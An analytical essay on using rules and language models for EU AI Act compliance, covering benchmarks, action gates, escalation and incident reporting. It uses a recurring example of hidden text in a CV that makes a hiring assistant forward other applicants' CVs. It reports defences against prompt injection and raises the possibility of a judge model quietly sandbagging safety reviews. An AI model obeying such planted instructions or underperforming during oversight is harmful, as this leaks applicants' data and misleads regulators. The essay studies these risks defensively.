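| Reading of the exception | Verdict | Models whose rules gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Police use counts only if the data were lawfully acquired | Prohibited | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 |
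| Police use is an exception by itself | Not prohibited | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 |

The European Commission and civil society groups also read this sentence differently, so the split reflects open texture in the law. One model's draft would present a single reading as a definite rule and omit the alternative, but a developer who asks several models can learn which sentences need a lawyer's decision. The models might have agreed more often if Vernie and Grabmair had given them the official guidelines and related articles that a lawyer would consult, rather than the provision alone.

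*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an earlier project that divided the work sensibly. GPT-4o drafted and revised the Prolog rules, while a human engineer kept control of the legal interpretation.

Using language models to update rules when laws are amended also requires care. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a test in which language models incorporated amendments into German statutes and got the new text exactly right in only half of the single steps. A compliance tool that updated itself this way could apply rules that differ from the enacted law.

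### Filling in the form

A model could also read the ranking company's manual, contracts and sales pages and fill in the compliance form. This would help most with general assistants, because the Commission's draft test depends on everything the provider publishes, and a model could reread it all whenever the website changed.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) combines such reading with formal rules to apply Chinese criminal law. In its example, a man sells 10 grams of MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later turns himself in. Two language-model agents independently extract the facts from the case description, and a solver applies the relevant articles and the official quantity thresholds. The solver can prove that its result follows from the facts and the rules, but not that the facts are correct. If both agents misread 10 grams as 100, the proof would still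 be valid, but the prison sentence would be far too long.

For the applicant ranker, the difficult entries are judgements such as whether a task is "preparatory". A language model can answer, but the rule receives only a tick. The tool could at least store the passage the model relied on, so that a reviewer could see whether the answer was based on a description of the software or on a slogan.

### AIReg-Bench

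The most ambitious option is to give a language model a system's documentation and the law, and ask whether the system complies. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIReg-Bench*. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, so the team had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, write 120 excerpts. The model first invented high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it then wrote instructions on whether and how the system should violate that article. Finally, it wrote documentation to match. The team intended a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show violations.

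Six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated the excerpts, with three raters per excerpt, scoring the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. The raters disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management for a credit scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5.

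Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. The table compares their ratings with the median human score. Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. A positive bias means the model's ratings were more lenient than the lawyers'.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
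| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its kappa is higher than the lawyers' alpha, but this does not make it a better judge than they are. The two statistics measure agreement differently, and taking the median of three scores removes much of the individual strictness and leniency that lowered the lawyers' agreement with one another.

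The direction of the errors matters more for a company seeking clearance. The model o3 mini scored 54 per cent of the excerpts higher than the lawyers did and only 2 per cent lower. Asking it to be "harsh" and "critical" could make GPT-4o less lenient, but made its scores worse on the other measures.

The largest doubt is about the documents, because gpt-4.1-mini wrote each violation into the text, where a careful reader could find it. A real vendor that never checked its old CVs for bias may not mention the subject, or may write that it checked them. The lawyers found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but documents with visible violations test reading more than investigation.

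### Sorting systems by risk level

Every system in AIReg-Bench was high-risk by design. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier step, classifying systems by risk, in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They had gpt-oss-120b write 339 short scenarios at four risk levels. Another model, mistral-small3.2, then received relevant articles of the Act and assigned a level to each scenario.

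| Risk level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label, and F1, which combines them, is high only if both are high. The model correctly labelled about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and labelled far too many systems "limited". Davvetas and colleagues explain that the Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems at length but does not clearly define the two lower levels.

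Hand-written rules are good at identifying minimal-risk systems, because minimal risk is whatever remains when no other category applies. A program needs only a final "otherwise" line, while the language model has to decide each time that no other category applies. Most of its mistakes on harmless software were to rate it as too risky, but it also missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels. Each scenario's label is the risk level that gpt-oss-120b was prompted to write for, and Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the data. They also tie the limited level partly to Article 10, although that article's data requirements apply to high-risk systems. They tested one medium-sized model in a simple set-up, as a demonstration, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

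### Five laws for three dollars

A vendor that sells its ranker abroad has to comply with several laws at once. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool for this. The user fills in a 23-section form, which took study participants 28 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4 then compares the sections with the articles of five laws: the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. The tool skips irrelevant pairs, such as contact details paired with an article on risk assessment, which cuts the number of comparisons from 4,907 to 2,204. It scores the rest from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation).

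A complete run cost about $3 and took less than two minutes. Adding a law as long as the EU AI Act cost $4.44 and took about two minutes, excluding the optional human review. This is a large improvement in upkeep over XCON, for which DEC needed about a year to train one new maintainer.

To check the scores, three lawyers each spent nearly nine hours rating 324 pairs, at $50 an hour. PASTA came within one point of their median on 94 per cent of the pairs, but the rank correlation was only 0.63. The 94 per cent is partly due to the many low-severity cases, since any low score is close to zero. The tool tended to score severe violations too low. For a company deciding whether to release a product, that is the less safe direction, although Yang and colleagues call it conservative.

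### Results on newer models

Models have improved a great deal since these tests. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Five were specialist assistants and three were general baselines, two of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.5. Experts wrote a short checklist for each question, and an answer had to satisfy every item.

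| System | Fully correct answers | Exact references found |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Older general system with web search | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 66.0% |

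The best specialists were hardly more correct than gpt-5.5, but they were better at citing the exact paragraph and gave shorter answers, which makes their work easier to check.

The criterion that the systems failed most often concerns whether software that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The checklist requires a clear "no", and the systems failed in 45 of 48 gradings, typically because they answered "not necessarily". That answer is more careful, because such software is high-risk if it profiles people and can also lose its exemption as part of a larger system. Virgolin and colleagues accept that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

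Other failures were more clearly mistakes. In one case, a contractor that runs a gas supply service fine-tunes a licensed system and uses it under its own brand, so the contractor may have the duties of both a provider and a user. The tested systems failed to cover both sets of duties in 39 of 48 gradings.

A language model, gpt-5.4, graded each answer three times, and the overall scores varied by less than 1 per cent. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled judgements. But grading against a short checklist is much easier than judging a whole product, and the test does not show whether an assistant would give the same answer if asked again another day.

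The benchmark also uses the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus. One question still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off date for existing high-risk systems, so an assistant could lose marks for giving the current cut-off.

### Rules that wait for automation

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that the cost of compliance may fall sharply if models keep improving. AI companies are building agents that can do more and more computer work, which includes much of compliance. Agents could track changes in the law, write transparency reports, run safety tests and correspond with regulators. Other duties would stay expensive, such as guarding a data centre, using human testers or waiting six months before releasing a model.

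The legal scholar Paul Ohm goes further, predicting in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) that the cost of compliance will fall so close to zero that it will no longer count as an objection to most new rules. His prediction covers the cost of paperwork and analysis, but not the cost of changing the product. The applicant ranker's vendor might get its documentation almost for free and still have to pay to replace a biased dataset.

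O'Keefe and Frazier propose to write falling costs into the law through an "automatability trigger", which delays a rule until software can automate compliance with it. Their example is an imaginary American law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. In plain words, with figures that they offer only as illustrations, the trigger is:

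```
IF   software exists that can tell whether a model is covered
AND  it wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that are not covered
     and misses at most 1% of those that are
AND  every affected firm can use it on fair terms,
     for at most $10,000 per model
AND  it produces a summary that a person can easily review
THEN the law takes effect one month after
     the Secretary of Commerce determines all this
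```

With a trigger, nobody has to guess a date. The EU guessed one for its high-risk rules and then had to postpone it. A trigger would also protect small firms from costs that only large ones can bear, and software developers would know that there will be a market for their tools.

The accuracy condition would be very hard to verify. A tool that misses 1 per cent of covered models has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching every one in a test of n such models, and that chance falls below 5 per cent only when n reaches 299. There may not be 299 independently developed models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. For a vaguer law, experts would also have to agree on the right answers, and the lawyers in AIReg-Bench often disagreed.

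The trigger could also come too late. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument published in Lawfare, O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a government opposed to regulation could delay its decision. They expect AI that is too weak to automate compliance to be less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. Hiring is an exception, because a very simple program can learn from a firm's past decisions to prefer men. Applicants would have to wait for protection until a much more advanced program could check the simple one.

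### A cheaper check of the same rule

A cheaper check does not improve the rule. PASTA could compare the assistant in the recruitment mailbox with every article of five laws and still miss the leak, if neither the form nor the articles mention text from strangers. Ohm argues that a law is not good just because complying with it costs nothing. He also worries that low compliance costs will tempt legislators to write rules too complex for people to understand.

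Unlike hand-written rules, language models can raise a danger that nobody put on the form. Yang and colleagues mention two tools, ExploreGen and Farsight, that use language models to suggest possible uses and harms from a description of a system. A model trained on text about prompt injection might well point out the mailbox leak. But nobody has a complete list of hazards to check its suggestions against, so a long answer doesn't prove that it found the important one.

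### One model, many verdicts

Lawyers make mistakes too, but different lawyers tend to make different ones. In AIReg-Bench, the strict rater's scores and the lenient rater's scores could partly offset each other. If thousands of companies rely on one model, a single misreading affects all of them.

Asking several models helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three judges wrongly clears 10 per cent of unlawful systems. If their errors are independent, all three would clear only one unlawful system in a thousand. If they all make the same mistakes, they would still clear 10 per cent, and their agreement would make the verdict look safer than it is.

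Vernie and Grabmair found such a shared error in rules about unfair contract terms. Under EU law, a term drafted in advance counts as one the customer did not negotiate. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both treated this as the whole definition, although a customer may also have had no say over a term the seller made up on the spot. The solver detects only disagreements, so it could not detect a mistake both models made.

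A shared mistake is at least easier to repair. Once someone finds it, the developer can correct the tool and rerun all the old cases, which is hardly possible with the past advice of a thousand lawyers.

### Is the judge impartial?

The vendor writes the documents that the model judges, so it has a motive and an opportunity to influence the verdict. One participant in the PASTA study said that if the tool flagged something, they might simply remove it from the documentation. A vendor could also run the same model privately and reword its documents until the score improved, or hide an instruction in them, like the applicant who put white text in a CV.

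Automatic repair could have the same effect even if nobody is dishonest. Marino and Lane propose pairing their inspector with a "mechanic", a program that edits the system's code, data and documents until the inspector reports no faults. If the inspector's test for one kind of fault is too lenient, the mechanic may leave that fault in place. This is one reason they want the information to be verifiable as well as complete and current.

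A model may also favour some systems over others. Virgolin and colleagues cite research in which language models judging chat answers tended to prefer their own. It is unknown whether a model would show the same preference for an applicant ranker built on itself, but an auditor could avoid the risk by using a judge from another developer.

The quality of a model's work might also depend on how someone describes the task. Suppose a model acting as a judge examined a vendor's file carefully when told the task was a routine check, but less carefully when told it was a safety investigation. The vendor would get a better verdict in the second case, and readers of the report couldn't tell why.

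A company could test for this fault by submitting the same file under both descriptions and comparing the verdicts. It would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced its judge with a newer model, because the new one might behave differently.

The finding matters more for the technical duties that O'Keefe and Frazier hope to automate, such as red-teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is much closer to the work in OpenAI's tests. A model that quietly made less effort would find fewer weaknesses, and its report would look the same as a report on a safer system.

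## What do rules still do well, and what has to be added to them?

Rules can settle many compliance questions without human or machine judgment. For example, the provider of a general-purpose model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A rule can determine whether this deadline applies from the release date alone. It gives the same answer every time and can show the line it applied, so using a language model would only add a chance of error.

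### Closed questions

Rules suit closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers and depend on facts that someone can look up, such as a date or whether a required document exists, but not whether the document is any good. Some prohibitions are nearly closed questions too. For example, a developer normally knows whether it has scraped faces from the internet to build a database. But the ban on manipulative AI depends on "significant harm", which somebody has to judge.

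A single duty can contain both kinds of question. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, covers only models with systemic risk. It sets these deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
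|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement, and a program can easily work out the date. But if the assistant in the recruitment mailbox leaks four hundred CVs, a lawyer has to decide whether this is a serious cybersecurity breach, an infringement of the applicants' rights or both. A careful tool would display the five-day deadline until the lawyer decides.

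### Permitted actions and known hazards

Rules can also limit what a system may do. Suppose the employer uses a list of known hazards to block the assistant's emails if they contain passwords or go to competitors. The hidden instruction in the CV is to forward the other CVs to an unknown address, which the list doesn't cover, so the email goes through.

Suppose the employer lists permitted actions instead. The assistant may read the applications folder, fill in a ranking table and answer applicants from a template. Forwarding is not on the list, so the software blocks it, even if the person who wrote the list had never heard of hidden instructions.

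| | List of known hazards | List of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harmful action | Goes through | Blocked |
| Unforeseen useful action | Goes through | Blocked |
| Who notices the mistake | Perhaps nobody, until the harm appears | The user, immediately |

Permitted-action lists are easier to maintain for the reason given in the last row. A recruiter who can't forward a CV to a colleague will complain, and the employer can then extend the list. R1 improved through the same kind of feedback. But after enough complaints, the employer may permit everything.

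A list of permitted actions does not prevent harm from the actions on it. For example, an assistant that ranks people needs permission to fill in the ranking table, so it can still put the wrong person at the top.

### What a gate costs in legitimate work

Checks on actions are useful partly because an agent's mistakes are easy to overlook. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a low-cost agent and found that 78 per cent of its failures were silent. A booking ended up in the wrong state, for example, but no tool reported an error. Hand-written checks before each change prevented a known class of these failures but did not guarantee that the agent would complete the task.

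Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured both the benefit and the cost of such checks. A language model first turns a company's written policy into rules. After that, an ordinary program called a gate checks every action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it within microseconds. The gate relies on what the user has written and what tools have returned, never on the agent's own claims. In simulated customer service, it had this effect on actions that changed a booking or an order:

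| | Changes that broke the policy, without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Online shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

Many of the violations were changes that the customer had not confirmed. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8 and 13.6 per cent, still well above the rates with the gate. The figures cover only the policy clauses that the researchers encoded in their checker. On a single attempt, the agent's success rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent for the airline and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent for the shop, but neither change was statistically significant.

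The gate interfered more with legitimate work in another set of tests, on prompt injection. In banking, attacks succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time without the gate and never with it. But when there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 5 percentage points in travel, 8.3 in banking and 76 in the workplace chat service Slack.

How much the gate interfered with ordinary tasks depended mainly on whether those tasks involve names or addresses that the agent finds by reading. For example, a customer asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. The gate allows payments only to recipients the customer has named or paid before, so it blocks this one. An attacker's account number would also appear only in a document, so the gate can't allow the bill's number on that basis without also allowing the attacker's.

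Hiring would be a difficult case for the same reason, since the assistant finds applicants' email addresses in their CVs. The employer could have applicants enter their address in a separate field and let the assistant write only to that address, using the template.

### Testing the gate itself

A badly written rule can block everything. Yu, Kim and Choi found that a draft rule for "authenticate the user before any action" also blocked the two tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could start. When they left out all their automatic checks on the drafts, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

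Other bad rules pass such checks. One telecoms rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully without it. The researchers found this by replaying the rules over records of past conversations. An employer could do the same with a month of the assistant's logs before switching on a gate.

Past records show which useful actions a rule would have blocked, but they may contain few of the harmful ones it should block. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a similar rule engine, notes that a deterministic program can still be incorrect. It recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by independent authors, who are less likely to overlook the same cases as the rule writer.

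### A separate list for each task

A fixed list of permitted actions suits a general assistant badly because the right actions depend on the request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool for sending money, which an agent needs to refund someone but not to summarise an inbox. A fixed list must either permit the tool, which means money could be stolen while the agent summarises an inbox, or forbid it, which prevents refunds.

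Their system uses a language model to write new limits for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hidden line in a CV cannot influence it. The simplest limit is a list of permitted tools. Sapien's own rules are more specific. For example, they can allow a refund only if the agent has just found both the recipient and the amount in last week's transactions.

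| | List of permitted tools | Sapien's finer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks lost, out of 97 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Attacks blocked, short tasks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks blocked, long tasks | 32% | 65% |

The ranges in the table cover four language models, but the figures for long tasks come from one model. The attack figures are for cases where the attacker already has full control of the agent, so they measure what the limits achieve without the agent's own caution.

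Sapien failed some tasks because the model incorrectly predicted data it had not been given. In one case, its rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". The rules are also only as narrow as the request, so "handle my inbox" produces very broad permissions.

More than four-fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of a text. In the long tasks, one attacker aimed to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" while the agent summarised interview feedback. A rule can restrict the agent to one file, but it can hardly check whether the summary is faithful. Limits on actions can therefore protect the mailbox much better than they can protect a fair ranking, so somebody still has to assess whether the system ranks candidates fairly.

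### Triggers for a fresh assessment

Rules can determine when that assessment should happen. The employer might use this one:

```
IF   the assistant gains a tool, a source of data or a new regular use
THEN assess it again before anyone uses the change
```

This rule would apply when the employer connects the assistant to the recruitment mailbox. The person writing it only needs to know that connections can be dangerous, not that this one is. Because a false alarm leads to just one unnecessary review, a rule that triggers a review can be much cruder than one that returns a verdict.

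The Code of Practice contains similar triggers. A provider must update its risk report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools or more computing per answer, or people have started to use it differently. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the assessment as a cycle that the provider repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

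These triggers depend on whether a change is "material", so somebody still has to judge whether it is. A provider could make a series of small changes, none of them material on its own. Triggers that are too sensitive can overload assessors. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

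### Escalation

Escalation means sending a case to a human or to a fuller assessment when the rules cannot settle it. To do this, a tool has to distinguish a system that matches a description of something harmless from one that matches no description at all. If a system matches none, "not high-risk" can be a valid result for legal duties, but for hazards the tool should return "unmatched" and send the case to a reviewer.

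At a large employer, the reviewer might be a compliance officer or a safety engineer. A small vendor would probably have to pay an outsider, so it has a reason to describe its product in familiar terms that the rules can match.

Reviewers can also fail. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that reviewers may be under pressure to decide quickly, and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even if nobody understands the system. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding by, among other things, explaining the system, predicting its behaviour and challenging the argument for its safety. For example, the hiring assistant's reviewer could predict how the assistant will handle a CV that contains a hidden instruction, and then test the prediction. Barrett and colleagues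 designed tests of this kind for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

Software can help select the cases that need human review. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes a panel of language models that score an AI system's answers against legal criteria, with a person deciding whenever the scores differ too much. Four small models agreed with the reference answers only 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time on 49 test cases, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. When models are this unreliable, their disagreement may have little to do with whether the law is unclear. Larger models would probably do better, but the panel would not escalate a case if they all made the same mistake.

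### An invented example

This invented example shows how much escalation can add. A tool assesses 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are hazardous, 30 in known ways and 20 in new ways. The rules catch 28 of the known cases and none of the new ones, or 56 per cent of the hazardous systems.

The tool also marks 200 systems as unmatched and escalates them. These include 15 of the 20 new cases, and the reviewers catch 12 of the 15. This raises the total caught to 40 of the 50 hazardous systems, or 80 per cent. Of the remaining ten, the rules missed two known cases and the reviewers missed three new ones. The other five never reached a reviewer because they looked like familiar, harmless products.

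If r is the share of new cases that the tool recognises as unmatched, and s is the share of those that the reviewers catch, then:

> hazardous systems caught = 28 + 20 × r × s

In the example, r is 0.75 and s is 0.8. The table shows the share of all 50 hazardous systems caught with other values.

| New cases recognised as unmatched | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch all |
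|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 15 of 20 | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| 20 of 20 | 72% | 88% | 96% |

Perfect reviewers who receive only 5 of the new cases do slightly worse than poor reviewers who receive 15. An employer that hires better reviewers therefore gains little if its tool rarely flags cases as unfamiliar.

The tool could recognise every new case by escalating all 972 systems that the rules did not flag, but the reviewers would then have less time for each. At two hours per system, the 200 reviews take 400 hours. The same 400 hours would allow about 25 minutes for each of the 972 systems, and s would probably fall.

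If the reviewers wrongly flag a tenth of the 185 systems they see that have no new hazard, they produce about 18 false alarms and only 12 correct findings. They may also stop looking carefully when most of the systems they see are harmless.

### Searching for risks nobody has listed

When no rule matches a system, the reviewer needs another way to look for hazards and can start with a checklist. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) compiled one from the literature at the engineering company Siemens and tried it on AI for a power grid. They chose the entries with that use in mind, so the list mainly covers deep neural networks, and they planned to extend it. A checklist reminds reviewers of hazards other people have found, but it leaves out any that its sources missed.

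The Code of Practice requires providers of models with systemic risk to search more broadly for risks. They start with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each, they consider what the model can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to, drawing on incidents, near misses and information about similar models. They then write scenarios of how the harm could happen. They must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must also assess specified risks, such as help with chemical or biological attacks, whatever they find in the search.

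The provider looks for risks in its own product, so it has a commercial reason to stop early. The specified risks could also take up most of its attention. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's first draft, warned that risks with better recent evidence would probably get too few resources. The Code covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it would probably not cover an unfair ranking that a much older model could have produced.

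Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how likely a chain of events is and how much damage it would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, replace the engineers' list of components with four groups of "aspects": a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of interacting with the world, and the areas of life it affects. Assessors examine each aspect in several ways. For the hiring assistant, this might produce the following:

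| Question | Possible answer for the hiring assistant |
|---|---|
| What becomes possible if one aspect is as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stay the same? | If it can write to any address, it can send out the whole mailbox |
| What harm could it do by succeeding at something nobody wants? | It follows a hidden instruction perfectly |
| What harm could it do by failing at its task? | It overlooks qualifications in a CV with an unusual layout |
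| How could one aspect make another more dangerous? | Reading strangers' text turns the ability to send email into a way to leak files |

The assessors then trace each path from the system to the harm, rate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their assumptions. This is most useful for risks that people understand in general but have overlooked in the particular system. The mailbox leak is an example, because security researchers knew about prompt injection but the employer's form did not mention it.

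Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they chose breadth over depth. The estimates are also rough. If each band covers a factor of ten and an assessor is one band too low on both likelihood and severity, the estimated risk is a hundred times too low.

### Monitoring after release

The five familiar-looking systems in the invented example would reach users without a review, so somebody has to monitor how they behave in use. Dussert calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system stays compliant once it has passed an assessment, because people can change how they use it even if the software stays the same.

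The Code requires providers to monitor their models once they are on the market. Its suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

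A provider can still miss harm that appears only in its customers' records. It may see that the assistant ranked four hundred CVs, but not whom the employer hired. The employer is better placed to monitor this, and could have recruiters read twenty randomly chosen CVs from the bottom half of every ranking, without knowing their rank, and count how many deserved an interview. This would reveal a ranking that often puts good applicants near the bottom, but could easily miss one that does so only to a small group, such as people who took a year off through illness.

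### Incident reports that change the rules

Incident reports can turn new hazards into known ones. Under the Code, a provider must describe the chain of events behind a serious incident, analyse its root cause and state what it has done in response. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and submit a final version within 60 days after that. When providers next look for risks, they must also consider near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, for example because a recruiter noticed the strange address before approving the email.

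Harm can be reported only if somebody notices it. Somebody may notice a leak of CVs when the files appear online, but a rejected applicant has little to report, because the rejection letter looks the same whether or not the ranking was fair. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them, although under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, so the developer of a compliance tool may learn about an incident only if someone publishes it. They then have to work out which attributes made the incident possible, write a rule for them, and add the case to the tests that every later version of the tool must pass.

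For the mailbox leak, the developer would also need to add a question to the form about whether the system reads text from strangers. Forms that customers have already completed lack the answer, so the new rule cannot yet assess their systems. Until they answer, the tool should treat the entry as missing and escalate the case, because a default of "no" would clear every assistant that has the same fault.
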